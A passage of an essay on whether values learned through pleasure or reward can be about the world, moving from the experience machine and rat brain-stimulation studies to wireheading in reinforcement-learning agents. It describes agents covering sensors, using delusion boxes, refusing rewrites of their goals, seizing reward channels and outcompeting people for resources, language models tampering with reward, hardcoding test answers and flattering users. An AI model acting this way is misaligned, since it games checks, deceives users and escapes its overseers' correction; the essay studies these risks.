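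The pill is closer to the father's button than the machine is, because it changes how a person feels without giving her false beliefs about the world. A little over half of the respondents would take it, and 89 per cent would take another pill Hindriks and Douven offered, which improves how well a person functions. Many people seem fairly comfortable with artificial good feeling as long as they still understand what is happening around them. They may think of the pill as like wine, which few people regard as a threat to everything else they care about.

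According to Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, hedonists say the survey results show no widespread intuition against hedonism. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still holds that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse the experience machine, and adds that people find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life. But Second Life users interact with other people, and the friends they make there are real, so the example doesn't show that experience alone would satisfy them.

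The surveys fit best with the view that most people want pleasure very much, also want other things, and will trade one for the other. A minority of respondents, though, would enter the machine on almost any terms. An anti-realist can explain why she refuses to enter it herself, but she can't tell those people that they have overlooked a fact about what is valuable.

### If pleasure taught us to want reality

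In 2000 the philosopher Matthew Silverstein gave hedonists a better reply, which doesn't depend on finding fault with the surveys. He can accept that people want reality, because he has an explanation of how they came to want it. On his view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, pleasure is central to human motivation and determines how all our desires form. Suppose a girl learns that a friend was only pretending to like her, and is miserable for a month. She learns from experiences like this to care whether her friends are sincere, because sincere friends usually make her happier in the end. Years later, someone offers her a machine in which false friends would never disappoint her. She refuses out of a habit she formed through pleasure, even though she would get more pleasure from the machine.

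The encyclopedia answers that if people sought only pleasure, they would choose the machine, and most don't. Defenders of the theory have to suppose that people who consciously choose less pleasure are driven by an unconscious desire for it, and they have no independent evidence for this. A weaker defense is more plausible. Some people may refuse simply because the thought of climbing into the tank is unpleasant, just as some people avoid the dentist even though they would be better off going. Nozick told his readers to disregard this distress, but they may not have managed to.

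Even if pleasure did form all our desires, it wouldn't follow that they are all desires for pleasure. A boy may come to believe that the earth is round because his teacher smiled whenever he said so, but his belief is about the earth. Similarly, the father may have come to care about his daughter partly because holding her as a baby felt good. To find out what he wants now, we have to ask what would satisfy him.

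Suppose a father must choose between two futures. In one, his daughter recovers from an illness, but he believes until he dies that she didn't. In the other, she dies, but he believes that she is well. If he wants only to feel good, he should choose the second. Many fathers would choose the first without hesitating. A hedonist may say that such a father chooses it for the comfort of knowing, at that moment, that she will recover. But that comfort is brief and years of grief follow it, so the first future would be a terrible choice for anyone seeking comfort. Knowing that she will recover also comforts him only because he already wants her to live.

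Silverstein's reply is a stronger objection to Nozick's larger claim. If people want contact with reality because it has usually brought them pleasure, their desire is poor evidence that such contact has value of its own. The anti-realist claims only that she wants her friends to be sincere, not that contact with reality has value of its own. After learning where her desire came from, she may keep it or decide that she no longer endorses it. Either way, she decides by thinking about the desire and its object, and its origin alone doesn't settle the matter.

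### Wanting without liking

Silverstein's premise that pleasure determines how every desire forms is also a claim about how brains work, and experiments on rats count against it. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, started from the common view that dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, produces pleasure. To measure pleasure in animals that can't describe it, he watched their faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar water, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. Human babies react in much the same way.

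In 1989 Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson used a toxin to destroy the dopamine neurons of a group of rats. The rats stopped eating and drinking, and would have starved without tube feeding. But when the researchers put sugar water into the rats' mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as before. They still seemed to enjoy food even though they would no longer cross the cage to get it, which suggests that dopamine does not produce pleasure.

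Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tried the reverse in 1991. They passed current into rats' lateral hypothalamus, near where Olds had placed his first probes. This stimulation makes a well-fed rat start eating again. The rats didn't lick their lips more at the taste of sugar, as they should have if the current made food taste better. If anything, they showed more signs of disliking it.

Berridge concluded that reward has at least two parts. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction. "Wanting" is the dopamine-driven pull that makes an animal approach something and work to get it. He puts both words in quotation marks because either process can happen without the animal being aware of it. On this account, Olds's rats may have kept pressing the lever because each pulse made them want the next one, whether or not they enjoyed any.

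In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge produced "wanting" for something that rats had only disliked. The rats learned that whenever a metal lever slid into the cage, a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea would follow, and they soon shrank from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt for the first time. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it. They had not yet tasted salt in their new state, so past pleasure could not have taught them to do that.

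A lick of the lips is evidence of pleasure in a rat, but it doesn't prove that the rat feels anything. Wanting and pleasure may also be less separate in humans. In 2019 Laura Ferreri and colleagues played music to 27 people who had taken, on separate occasions, a drug that raises dopamine levels, a drug that blocks dopamine and a placebo. The listeners reported more pleasure on the first drug and less on the second. A rat's urge to approach a lever also differs from a parent's wish for their children to do well. The salt experiment shows that an urge can arise without pleasure behind it. The father's considered concern for his daughter is more complicated, but since pleasure doesn't shape every urge, it would be surprising if it shaped every such concern.

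### Patients who pressed the button

A few people have had something like Olds's lever. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began putting electrodes deep in the brains of psychiatric and neurological patients in 1950. In 1963 he described two men who carried a small box with three buttons, each of which stimulated a different part of the brain. One man, who had narcolepsy, mostly pressed the button for the septal area, the region named in the title of Olds and Milner's paper. He said it felt as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one, and all the pressing left him nervous. The other man, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button that irritated him. It made him feel that he was about to remember something, and he kept pressing to bring the memory into focus.

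Heath's most notorious patient was a young gay man, known as B-19, whom he tried to make heterosexual in the early 1970s. B-19 pressed the button as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff disconnected him. Heath reported that B-19 felt pleasure and overwhelming euphoria, but Berridge has since questioned whether the electrode caused much pleasure. In the published accounts, the current made B-19 sexually aroused and eager to press again, but it never gave him an orgasm. His protests prove only that he wanted to keep pressing. Heath had also spent years arguing that the septal area was a pleasure centre, which is a reason to treat his descriptions with some care.

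In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues reported a sadder and clearer case. Surgeons had implanted an electrode in a middle-aged woman's thalamus to relieve her chronic pain. She discovered that it also produced erotic sensations, though never an orgasm, and that turning up the current strengthened them. At her worst she stimulated herself all day. She neglected her hygiene and her family, developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, then demanded it back.

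She enjoyed the sensations at first, so her case isn't one of wanting without any liking. But her enjoyment probably didn't keep pace with her use of the device, which in later years came with attacks of anxiety and long periods of doing almost nothing. A hedonist has no reason to recommend a button that someone presses without enjoying it, because pleasure is the only thing a hedonist thinks good. Pressing the button also doesn't show that the person values what it does. The woman spent whole days at the dial, but she showed what she thought of those days when she begged her family to take it away. An anti-realist can side with that judgement without appealing to any moral truth, because it was her own.

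This reply applies only to a wire that disappoints its user, and a better one may be possible. Berridge's group has found small areas in the rat brain, one about a cubic millimetre in size, where a tiny dose of an opioid drug makes the animal lick its lips more at the taste of sugar. A device that acted on similar areas in a human brain might produce real and lasting pleasure, as Niven's droud does.

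Most people don't seem to want a future of pure pleasure for everyone. In 2021 Kelly Inglis described a machine that would give all of humanity pure pleasure, with no simulated world, and only 5.3 per cent of her respondents thought this would be a good future. The father can agree with the other 94.7 per cent that pleasure isn't all he wants. He can enjoy the device for an evening, admit that the pleasure is real, and still want to call his daughter afterwards. But this doesn't protect him from a device that, like the drug, also changes what he wants.

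## Can a value learned through reward be about something other than the reward?

Even if the father came to care about his daughter because holding her felt good, his concern can still be about her. Computer scientists disagree about whether something similar is true of machines that learn from reward. They have had to be more exact than most philosophers because building an agent requires writing down how it chooses.

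In this literature, an agent is anything that selects actions, and it "values" whatever those actions aim at, whether or not it has feelings. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives an observation and a numerical reward. A learning rule then adjusts the agent so that behaviour that led to reward becomes more likely.

### How a signal can train an agent without becoming its goal

Suppose an engineer trains a robot to tidy rooms by pressing a button that delivers reward whenever the robot drops litter into a bin. At first the robot does this by accident. The learning rule strengthens whatever parts of its controlling network produced the movement, such as those that distinguish litter from carpet and steer the arm. After thousands of repetitions, the robot reliably carries litter to the bin. The reward caused the network to learn this behavior, but nothing in the network has to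 represent the reward.

Once the robot works well, the engineer can stop training it and disconnect the button, and the robot will keep collecting litter. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on LessWrong, distinguishes the success metric a learning process uses to shape an agent from the target states the agent then acts to bring about. For this robot, the metric is the reward and the target state is litter in the bin.

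People's training never stops, so both processes run in them at once. The essay adds that humans are born with very few target states, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback. So when the father reads a good letter, he enjoys the glow he feels, and the glow also helps maintain his concern for her. That makes it easy to mistake the glow for what the concern is about.

A reward might still become a goal. For example, a robot that has learned how the button works might come to pursue the button. Defining the two kinds of agent exactly helps show how that robot would differ from one that doesn't pursue the button.

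### Two formulas

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), start from an ideal agent that considers every possible future, assigns each a probability, and picks the action with the best average result. If the agent learns from reward, "best" means the most reward. In simplified notation, it chooses the action a that maximises

```
Σ P(f | h, a) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)
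```

Here h is everything the agent has done and observed so far, and f is a possible future. P(f | h, a) is the probability of that future if the agent takes action a now and chooses well afterwards. r₁ to rₘ are the rewards it would receive over the next m steps of that future, and Σ means adding up the results for all possible futures.

An agent with a world-directed value instead chooses the action that maximises

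```
Σ P(s | h, a) × U(s)
```

where s is a possible future state of the world and U is a utility function, a rule that gives each state a score. In the first formula the scores arrive from outside, as part of what the agent will observe, so anything that alters the observation alters the score. In the second, the agent applies a rule it has now to futures that it predicts now. An action might damage its sensors or even rewrite U, but those changes come too late to affect how the agent scores the action while deciding on it.

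The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed utility agents in 2012 as a way to avoid wireheading. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) links the contrast between reward-driven and utility agents to Nozick's experience machine, which only the reward-driven agent would enter. The main drawback of utility agents is that somebody must specify U by hand, unless the agent can learn what to value.

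Daniel Dewey drew a similar contrast in 2011. He called his alternative an observation-utility maximiser, because its utility function scores the agent's history of actions and observations, whereas the formula above scores states. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, an advanced reward-driven agent will work against each attempt its designers make to stop it from wireheading. If they instead give it a utility function of its own, the conflict disappears, because the agent no longer gains anything by wireheading.

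### The room

Suppose a robot has a sensor that reports how clean a room is, from 0 for filthy to 1 for spotless. The room starts at 0, and the robot has time either to clean it or to cover the sensor. Cleaning raises both the room's actual cleanliness and the sensor reading to 0.9. Covering the sensor raises the reading to 1.0 but leaves the room at 0.

| What the robot values | Score for cleaning | Score for covering the sensor | What it does |
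|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor's reading | 0.9 | 1.0 | Covers the sensor |
| Its own later belief that the room is clean | 0.9 | 1.0, if it also forgets what it did | Covers the sensor |
| The room's being clean, as its present model predicts | 0.9 | 0 | Cleans |

The robot that values the reading has made no mistake. It correctly predicts that the room will stay filthy, but cleaning the room matters to it only as one way to raise the reading.

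The robot that values believing the room is clean must do more to avoid cleaning it. If it remembers covering the sensor, it won't believe the reading, so it must also erase the memory, as the father tried to forget his deal with the secretary. If it can't erase the memory, it will clean the room, but only because it has no way to deceive itself.

Only the robot that values a clean room has a reason to clean even when it could trick its sensor instead. It uses the sensor as evidence of whether the room is clean, so it has a reason to keep the lens clear and perhaps to add a second sensor as a check. If a prankster covers the sensor while the robot is charging, the robot may wrongly conclude that the room is clean, but this is an ordinary mistake that it would want someone to correct.

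This robot would also turn down an offer to rewrite its utility function so that a filthy room scores 1, because it decides using its present function, which gives the filthy room 0. Similarly, the drug that would make the father want only a cup of tea fails when judged by his present concern for his daughter. The formula explains how an agent can refuse such a change without consulting any moral truth, but it doesn't justify the refusal, since a robot already rewritten to prefer filth would use the same formula to refuse to be changed back.

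The third robot does maximise the number its utility function computes, but it uses that number only to compare plans. If its goal were a high number, it would choose a plan that made the calculation come out high, for example by breaking the part that does the calculating. Instead, it predicts that this plan would leave the room filthy and gives it 0. Similarly, a shopper who keeps a running total because she wants to spend less has no reason to write down false prices.

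The sensor case also shows why a signal is poor evidence about the value of tampering with it. *Embedded Agency*, drawing on earlier work about corrupted reward, explains that in standard reinforcement learning, information about how good a state is comes from that state, so a corrupt state can be "self-aggrandizing". Once the robot covers the sensor, its only information about how well that turned out comes from the covered sensor. The father would be in the same position if he decided whether to keep using the button by how he felt while pressing it.

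### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau studied a more general form of tampering, using an imagined device called a delusion box. The box sits between an agent and the world and replaces the agent's observations with whatever the agent programs it to show. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) called the box a precise analogy to Olds and Milner's experiment, at least for agents that learn from reward. In both cases an action raises the reward directly.

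Ring and Orseau worked out how sure a reward-driven agent must be that such a box exists before it will certainly use it. Let p be the probability that the box exists, and r the average reward the agent expects without it, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Using the box brings at least p. Ignoring it brings at most p × r if the box exists, plus 1 − p if it doesn't. Using the box is better once p is greater than 1/(2 − r). A higher r raises this threshold, which delays the switch to the box but doesn't prevent it. A robot that can earn 0.5 by honest cleaning will have switched by the time it is 67 per cent sure of the box, and one that can earn 0.9 by the time it is 91 per cent sure.

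They also considered an agent with a goal but no reward signal, and it uses the box too. This agent counts its goal as achieved when its observations match a certain pattern, and it halves the value of success for every step of delay. If it could fake the pattern with the box in three steps or reach the real goal in ten, they calculate that it will use the box once it assigns a probability above 1 in 128 to the box existing.

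This result seems to contradict the claim that a utility function makes the problem disappear, but the two involve functions that score different things. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent scores only its observations, so a perfect picture counts as success even if it is fake. Dewey's agent scores a history that also includes its actions, so its designers could write the function to give no credit for a perfect picture that the agent has just programmed itself. An agent that scores predicted states of the world avoids the problem more directly. The father's values are therefore safe from the doctored letters only if he wants her to be well, because the secretary can completely satisfy a desire to read that she is well.

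An agent that seeks correct predictions also uses the box, to show itself a sequence so simple that it never guesses wrong. Of the four agents Ring and Orseau compared, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids relying on the box. This agent gains most from observations that rule out many of its current theories about the world, and it can't learn about the world from ones it programmed itself. Human curiosity is sometimes like this. A woman who wants to find out whether her husband is faithful learns nothing from a reassuring letter she forged herself.

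Ring and Orseau concluded that the other three agents are "not inherently interested in the environment, but only in some inner value". That is true of the agents they defined, but it doesn't follow for every agent with a goal, because the goal they gave their goal-seeking agent concerned only its own observations.

Wireheaded agents can also be active. In a second set-up, the environment could alter or delete the agent's program. Ring and Orseau argued that, under some simplifying conditions, the ideal reward-driven agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, because only losing its program can end its supply of reward. They compared its use of the box to human drug use, but noted that it keeps its ability to reason and to receive information. Unlike Olds's rats, which neglected everything except the lever, such an agent would act to prevent anyone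 from switching off its reward.

### Which kind does training produce?

The formulas show that both kinds of agent are possible, but not which kind a learner becomes after years of reward. Researchers disagree about that.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that trained agents will not generally make reward their main goal. In his account, reward reinforces the thoughts that led to it. If a man enjoys going out for pizza with friends, the reward reinforces thoughts such as that the shop is nearby and that it will be fun to see his friends. If he had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have reinforced that thought, and over time he might have come to pursue mainly reward. Turner expects most learners to start by thinking about the world, because they deal with things like pizza long before they have any idea of a reward signal.

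Turner disputed the common argument that training must produce agents that seek reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. Turner replied that training selects equally for everything that regularly accompanies reward. If a maze rewards an agent for reaching a red door, and nothing else in the maze is red, agents that seek red things do as well as agents that seek doors or reward. Natural selection likewise favoured those who left the most descendants, yet it produced people who often use contraception.

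He also rejected an appeal to theorems showing that some learning methods will eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. These theorems assume that the learner explores its options thoroughly. If that were true of people, anyone would end up travelling across the world for cocaine, provided it was rewarding enough. People don't explore that thoroughly, because some experiments are fatal and others change the person who tries them. A robot that already aims at tidy rooms and understands the button has a reason not to press it, because it can predict that doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves litter on the floor.

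Steven Byrnes similarly thinks that learners come to want noticeable things in the world that have tended to come just before reward. If an agent receives reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall, it will probably want the button pressed, and may try to take control of it. But it won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind it, even if it knows that this would produce the reward. If it did so once, its values would change and it would want to do it again. Until then, it judges the plan by its current values, and by those values the plan destroys what it wants. Byrnes compares this to people who understand how addictive drugs work and don't want to take them.

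A critic of Byrnes replied that this makes the agent's values fragile. A very simple agent might be satisfied by a video of someone pressing the button. A cleverer one would care about the button itself, and an even cleverer one would notice the wire and follow it to its own reward circuit. The critic couldn't see why learning should stop at the level the designers hoped for, and suspected that humans care about reality because evolution built them to, not because they learned to from reward in their own lives.

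Byrnes answered that an agent that keeps learning would soon lose interest in the video, since no reward follows it. Learning about the wire is different, because knowing how a reward arises doesn't by itself make anyone want the last step in the process. A woman can learn which chemicals her brain releases when she hugs her son without starting to want those chemicals instead of him.

The comparison with drugs supports Byrnes less than it appears to. Cocaine often ruins people's health and leaves them miserable, so someone who cared only about pleasure over a whole lifetime might refuse it too. A drug without these harms would be a better test, and the surveys about pills and machines suggest that many people would accept something like it. Turner himself thinks that most people, offered the pleasure of pizza without the pizza or the pizza without the pleasure, would take the pleasure unless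 they were very hungry. But people may want pizza for the pleasure it gives, which is not why they want children.

Byrnes's account explains why people refuse something before they try it and pursue it afterwards, as addicts often do, and as Kornblith's rats did with a place they had disliked. If it is right, the protection is also fragile, because one evening with the wire could remove it. The father doesn't need to know whether evolution or his upbringing did more to direct his concern towards his daughter, because either would make the concern about her.

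### The case for expecting agents to seize the reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached a more alarming conclusion in a 2022 paper, "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward". Cohen explains its central thought experiment in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box has a screen that shows, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is compared with how good it could be. The number is always right. A camera points at the screen, a program reads the number, and an agent receives it as reward and learns which actions raise it.

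While the agent is learning, two theories fit everything it has observed. Its reward could be the number on the box, or it could be whatever number the camera picks up. These are always the same as long as the camera has a clear view. An intelligent agent would see that it could test this by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. If its reward goes up to 1, it knows that its reward is the number the camera picks up, and that it no longer needs to improve the world to get a high reward.

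The agent would then have reason to make sure nobody ever took the paper away. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that, on certain assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. The reasoning resembles Ring and Orseau's argument about survival. A reward of 1 today doesn't guarantee a reward of 1 tomorrow, and more energy and defences always make tomorrow's reward slightly more likely.

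The argument applies only to an agent that can think of the camera theory and has no strong built-in preference for the box theory. The agent must also give up little by running the test compared with what it stands to gain, and it must be able to take control of the camera and keep it. These are plausible assumptions about a very capable agent. The thought experiment also assumes that the agent plans far ahead to maximise its expected reward, as in the first formula. An agent that considered only its very next reward would have little reason to spend a long time protecting the camera, which is one reason Cohen has looked at short-sighted agents as a safer design.

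Turner accepts that an agent built to calculate and maximise future reward would take control of its reward, but he denies that ordinary training usually produces such an agent. His 2022 argument was mainly about training methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without having it search through possible futures for the one with the most reward. He and Cohen therefore disagree more about whether anyone is likely to make a reward-maximiser than about what one would do.

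Turner's and Byrnes's arguments also depend on assumptions about the learner. It must form goals about the world before it can form goals about reward. It must not stumble on the wire early in training, when it can't yet predict what the wire will do to it. When it later learns about the wire, it must judge whether to use it by the goals it already has. Human childhood fits these assumptions fairly well. Children love their parents and pets long before they learn about dopamine, and parents keep addictive drugs away from them.

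### Language models that chase a score

Language models, by contrast, learn about reward before it is used to reinforce their behaviour, because developers first train them on huge amounts of text that includes descriptions of reward and of machines that pursue it. Turner has since said that he overlooked this in 2022. He now thinks a model is more likely to pursue reward directly than he did then, because training can strengthen the thoughts about reward that it already has, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce such a model by itself. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewarded a model for increasingly serious kinds of cheating, beginning with flattery, and then gave it a chance to alter the program that computed its reward. It did so in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials.

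By 2025, models often cheated in a less direct way. A model asked to write a program that would pass certain tests might write the expected answers into the program. Such a model is pursuing something other than the task its user had in mind, but its goal may be to pass the tests rather than to get reward. Its written reasoning doesn't show which goal it has, since "I want a high reward" may be a loose way of saying "I want to do this well". Turner has proposed a stricter test, in which researchers would repeatedly offer a model a choice between completing a task without reward and getting reward without completing the task. He would count the model as a reward-seeker if it chose the reward more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. This would apply only if nobody had trained or told the model to maximise reward. Researchers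 could repeat the test on a model that had never read about artificial intelligence, to find out whether the first model had merely picked up the idea from stories about machines.

### Agents that want several things

Brian Tomasik (2014), who writes about how to reduce suffering, takes a position between the two sides. He thinks simple learners sometimes wirehead by accident. For example, an animal may come across a drug, or a light-seeking robot may press itself against a bulb forever. He thinks more sophisticated agents should usually avoid wireheading, because they can predict that it would stop them from achieving what they now want. He presents this as speculation, and mentions having heard of artificial agents that wireheaded themselves.

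For Tomasik, the difference depends roughly on when an agent applies its standard. An agent that judges an action by the utility function it will have afterwards can rewrite that function to give everything the highest score, but if it judges by the function it has beforehand, the rewriting looks like a disaster. He therefore recommends designs in which an agent can't choose actions that interfere with its own beliefs. People have a partial safeguard like this, since nobody can believe something just by deciding to. A man running from a bear can't persuade himself that he is lying on a beach. But people can get round the safeguard by planning ahead, for example by joining a cult because they expect its members to convince them.

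Tomasik also allows for an agent that wants other things besides its own happiness. He suggests that a parent's utility function might give a weight of 1 to the parent's own happiness and 0.5 to each child's, with smaller weights for friends. He thinks such a parent would refuse a version of Nozick's machine that made him believe his whole family was happy, because it would satisfy only the part of the function about his own happiness.

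Whether the father refuses the machine depends on how happy he and his daughter would be in each case, and on how much weight he gives her happiness. Suppose his happiness is 6 out of 10 and hers is 8. Tomasik's weights count her happiness half as much as his own, so staying out scores 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 10. In the machine his happiness would rise to 10, while hers, without his help, would fall to 2. That scores 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11, so he should plug in, even though he knows what will happen to her and minds it. He would stay out only if he gave her happiness more than two-thirds of the weight he gives his own. A father can therefore care about what really happens to his daughter and still choose the machine, because he wants its pleasure more.

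## Is approval a safer basis for values than pleasure?

A father tempted by the machine might still hesitate if he imagined what his friends would say about him leaving his daughter to struggle while he lay in a tank. An approval signal is a reward signal that comes from the real or imagined good opinion of others. It looks harder to tamper with than pleasure, because other people form their own opinions.

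### Praise and being worthy of it

The philosopher Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), distinguished wanting praise from wanting to deserve it. He wrote that people naturally desire "not only to be loved, but to be lovely", meaning deserving of love. He thought a desire for approval alone would only have led them to fake virtue and hide their vices.

Smith considers a man whom others praise for something he didn't do. Suppose the father's friends admire him for nursing his daughter through a fever, when a neighbour did it. Smith thinks the father can take no satisfaction in this, because his friends are applauding someone else. Their praise should hurt him more than criticism would, since it reminds him of what he failed to do. If he had nursed her and nobody knew, he could still be content, because he could imagine what people would think of him if they found out.

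Plenty of people enjoy praise they haven't earned. Smith describes a liar who entertains company with adventures that never happened. He calls such people weak and superficial, but admits that their vanity is common. His argument shows that the desire for praise can be separate from the desire to deserve it, but not that everyone wants to deserve it.

Smith also suggests that the better desire, to deserve praise, comes from admiring certain people and wanting to resemble them. To tell whether we do, we have to look at our own conduct as we would look at theirs. Praise then pleases us partly as evidence that we have succeeded, and we depend on it most when we can't judge for ourselves. Poets can never be sure that a poem is good, and the French playwright Racine resolved to stop writing for the stage after his *Phèdre* had a lukewarm reception. The two best mathematicians Smith knew could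 prove their results and never seemed to mind when the public ignored them.

Someone like this treats praise as evidence, just as the robot that wanted a clean room treated its sensor reading, so faking the praise would defeat its purpose.

### Byrnes's account of approval

In 2025 Byrnes proposed a mechanism, "Approval Reward", that could explain how a brain rewards someone for conduct that nobody sees. He thinks the human brain has a built-in reward function with dozens of rules, such as that pain is bad and that food is good when we are hungry, and that part of this function responds to other people's feelings about us. That part responds most strongly when we and the other person are paying attention to each other. If a woman is talking to her friend Zoe, she gets a positive reward when Zoe seems pleased with her and a negative one when Zoe seems annoyed. The size of the reward depends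 on whether she sees the other person as a friend or an enemy and on how important the encounter feels. He thinks this is why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

Just imagining Zoe's pleasure immediately produces a fainter version of the same reward. Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing. After someone he respected complimented one of his essays, he felt a strong urge to reread it, and he eventually realized that he was picturing that person enjoying each paragraph. He explains pride the same way. The mechanism also discourages people from breaking rules even when they are certain that nobody will find out. Similarly, someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may feel anxious despite knowing that the spider can't escape.

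People also imagine how others would judge their desires. Suppose a man likes reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If his friends admire walkers and find readers embarrassing, he will probably think that he really wants to walk and that reading is a bad habit. With bookish friends, he would probably think the reverse. According to Byrnes, when the man thinks of himself as someone who wants to walk, he also pictures how he looks to others, so the thought itself comes with imagined approval or disapproval. Approval therefore influences which desires people take pride in, which ones they use willpower to support, and which they would keep if they could change themselves. If Byrnes is right, the values a person endorses on reflection depend heavily on whom she admires.

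Byrnes thinks this separates humans from simple reward maximisers. If an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever she noticed her robot following the rules, he would expect the robot to want to be seen following them, and to deceive her when that worked better. He also thinks an ordinary goal-directed machine will try to protect its goals, like the robot that would refuse to be rewritten to prefer a filthy room. People feel much less pressure to protect their desires, because they judge them largely by whether their friends and idols would admire them, and friends often admire someone who has outgrown an old desire.

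Approval can preserve human values, but it can also change them. It can keep the father devoted to his daughter even when nobody is watching. But if everyone he admired came to find such devotion embarrassing, the same signal would help him grow out of it, and he might be proud of the change.

### What his readers objected

The brain circuit is a hypothesis. Byrnes places it in small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified yet. The idea that approval works as a reward doesn't depend on this circuit. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that since early in human history, people have passed on norms by reinforcing behaviour with approval and punishing it with disapproval. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a different possibility, a "norm system" dedicated to learning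 the rules of one's surroundings, obeying them and punishing people who break them. Someone with such a system might keep a promise because she has absorbed the rule, without imagining anybody's approval.

One of Byrnes's readers argued that approval can't explain how people began to punish rule-breakers, because punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take it as a sign that the punisher values honesty. Byrnes replied that anger comes first. For example, if Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth campaigns for sushi, Alice gets angry with Beth for being in her way. Once everyone has learned that people get angry about things they dislike, onlookers can take anger at a liar as a sign that the angry person likes honesty, so the anger can win approval. The reader found this plausible.

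Byrnes had claimed that someone who saves up for a car for three months usually does so because she feels proud of saving from the start. Another reader complained that a concept that explains this can explain almost anything. She might equally well keep going because she enjoys picturing the car. His account does make some predictions, such as that people with unusually weak approval signals, as he thinks some sociopaths have, will feel hunger normally but not pride. Nobody in the discussion offered data on this.

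Another objection was that the desire for approval restrains only how people treat those whose opinions they value. People have often treated distant strangers callously, and few care what birds think of them. A machine with an approval signal might regard humans as we regard birds.

One reader felt a strong urge to remove the influence of approval after learning that our deepest desires are roughly whatever would impress our friends and idols. If many people would react this way, approval is not what they ultimately value, even if it shaped their values. Byrnes thinks most rebels are following the norms of some other group, so he could answer that such a person probably admires independent thinkers and wants to resemble them. That may be true, but it is hard to see what evidence would refute it.

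The objection closest to wireheading came from a reader who asked whether a machine with an approval signal would alter itself, or learn to fool people, to get more of it. Byrnes said he had strong concerns about this too. The reader thought humans were fairly safe because we can't edit our own minds and other people are hard to fool. People who pretend to be billionaires, for instance, usually get caught. But there are easier ways to win approval than faking great wealth.

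### Getting approval without deserving it

Suppose the father's friends admire men who call their grown children every week, and he has stopped calling. He can still get approval, from them or from other people.

He can deceive the people who judge him. He tells his friends that he calls every Sunday, and they think well of him. This works like the doctored letters, except that the false information goes to his friends and he knows the truth.

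He can also change what his friends approve of. Over several dinners he persuades them that grown children do better when their parents leave them alone, so they sincerely approve even though they know he never calls. A powerful man may not even need to argue. Byrnes considers himself unusually frank, yet he has noticed in himself a strong pull to please the famous people he admires, and he thinks this pull can turn a leader's staff into flatterers.

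The father can also change who judges him, by dropping the friends who disapprove and spending his evenings with men who never call their children either. Byrnes thinks people often do this without planning to. They find disapproving company unpleasant, so they drift away and find friends who like what they like. Imagined judges are even easier to replace, because the father only has to stop picturing his friends and start picturing a stern grandfather who would have thought weekly calls were soft.

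Smith's example of a man who bribes every judge in a court is a good test of whether someone wants approval as evidence or for its own sake. The man may win his lawsuit, but the verdict can't assure him that he was in the right, and if he had gone to court only to find that out, he would never have bribed anyone. Similarly, if the father wants his friends' opinion as evidence of what kind of father he is, he has no reason to lie to them, convert them or replace them, but if he wants the approval itself, he has reason to do whichever is easiest. Since none of these methods requires an electrode, approval may in practice be easier to wirehead than pleasure.

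### Language models that flatter their users

Language models are a well-measured case of approval that rests on a mistake. Developers train these models partly on users' satisfaction with their answers, which acts as an approval signal. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and models from Anthropic and Google, and found that they endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than humans did.

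The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes a user who had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model called this unconventional but said it seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

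Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Some participants got replies that endorsed what they had done, and others got replies that criticised it. The table compares the first group with the second.

| What participants did | Number | How far they thought they were in the right | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
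| The same, after hearing that a person or an AI wrote the reply | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Discussed a real quarrel of their own in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

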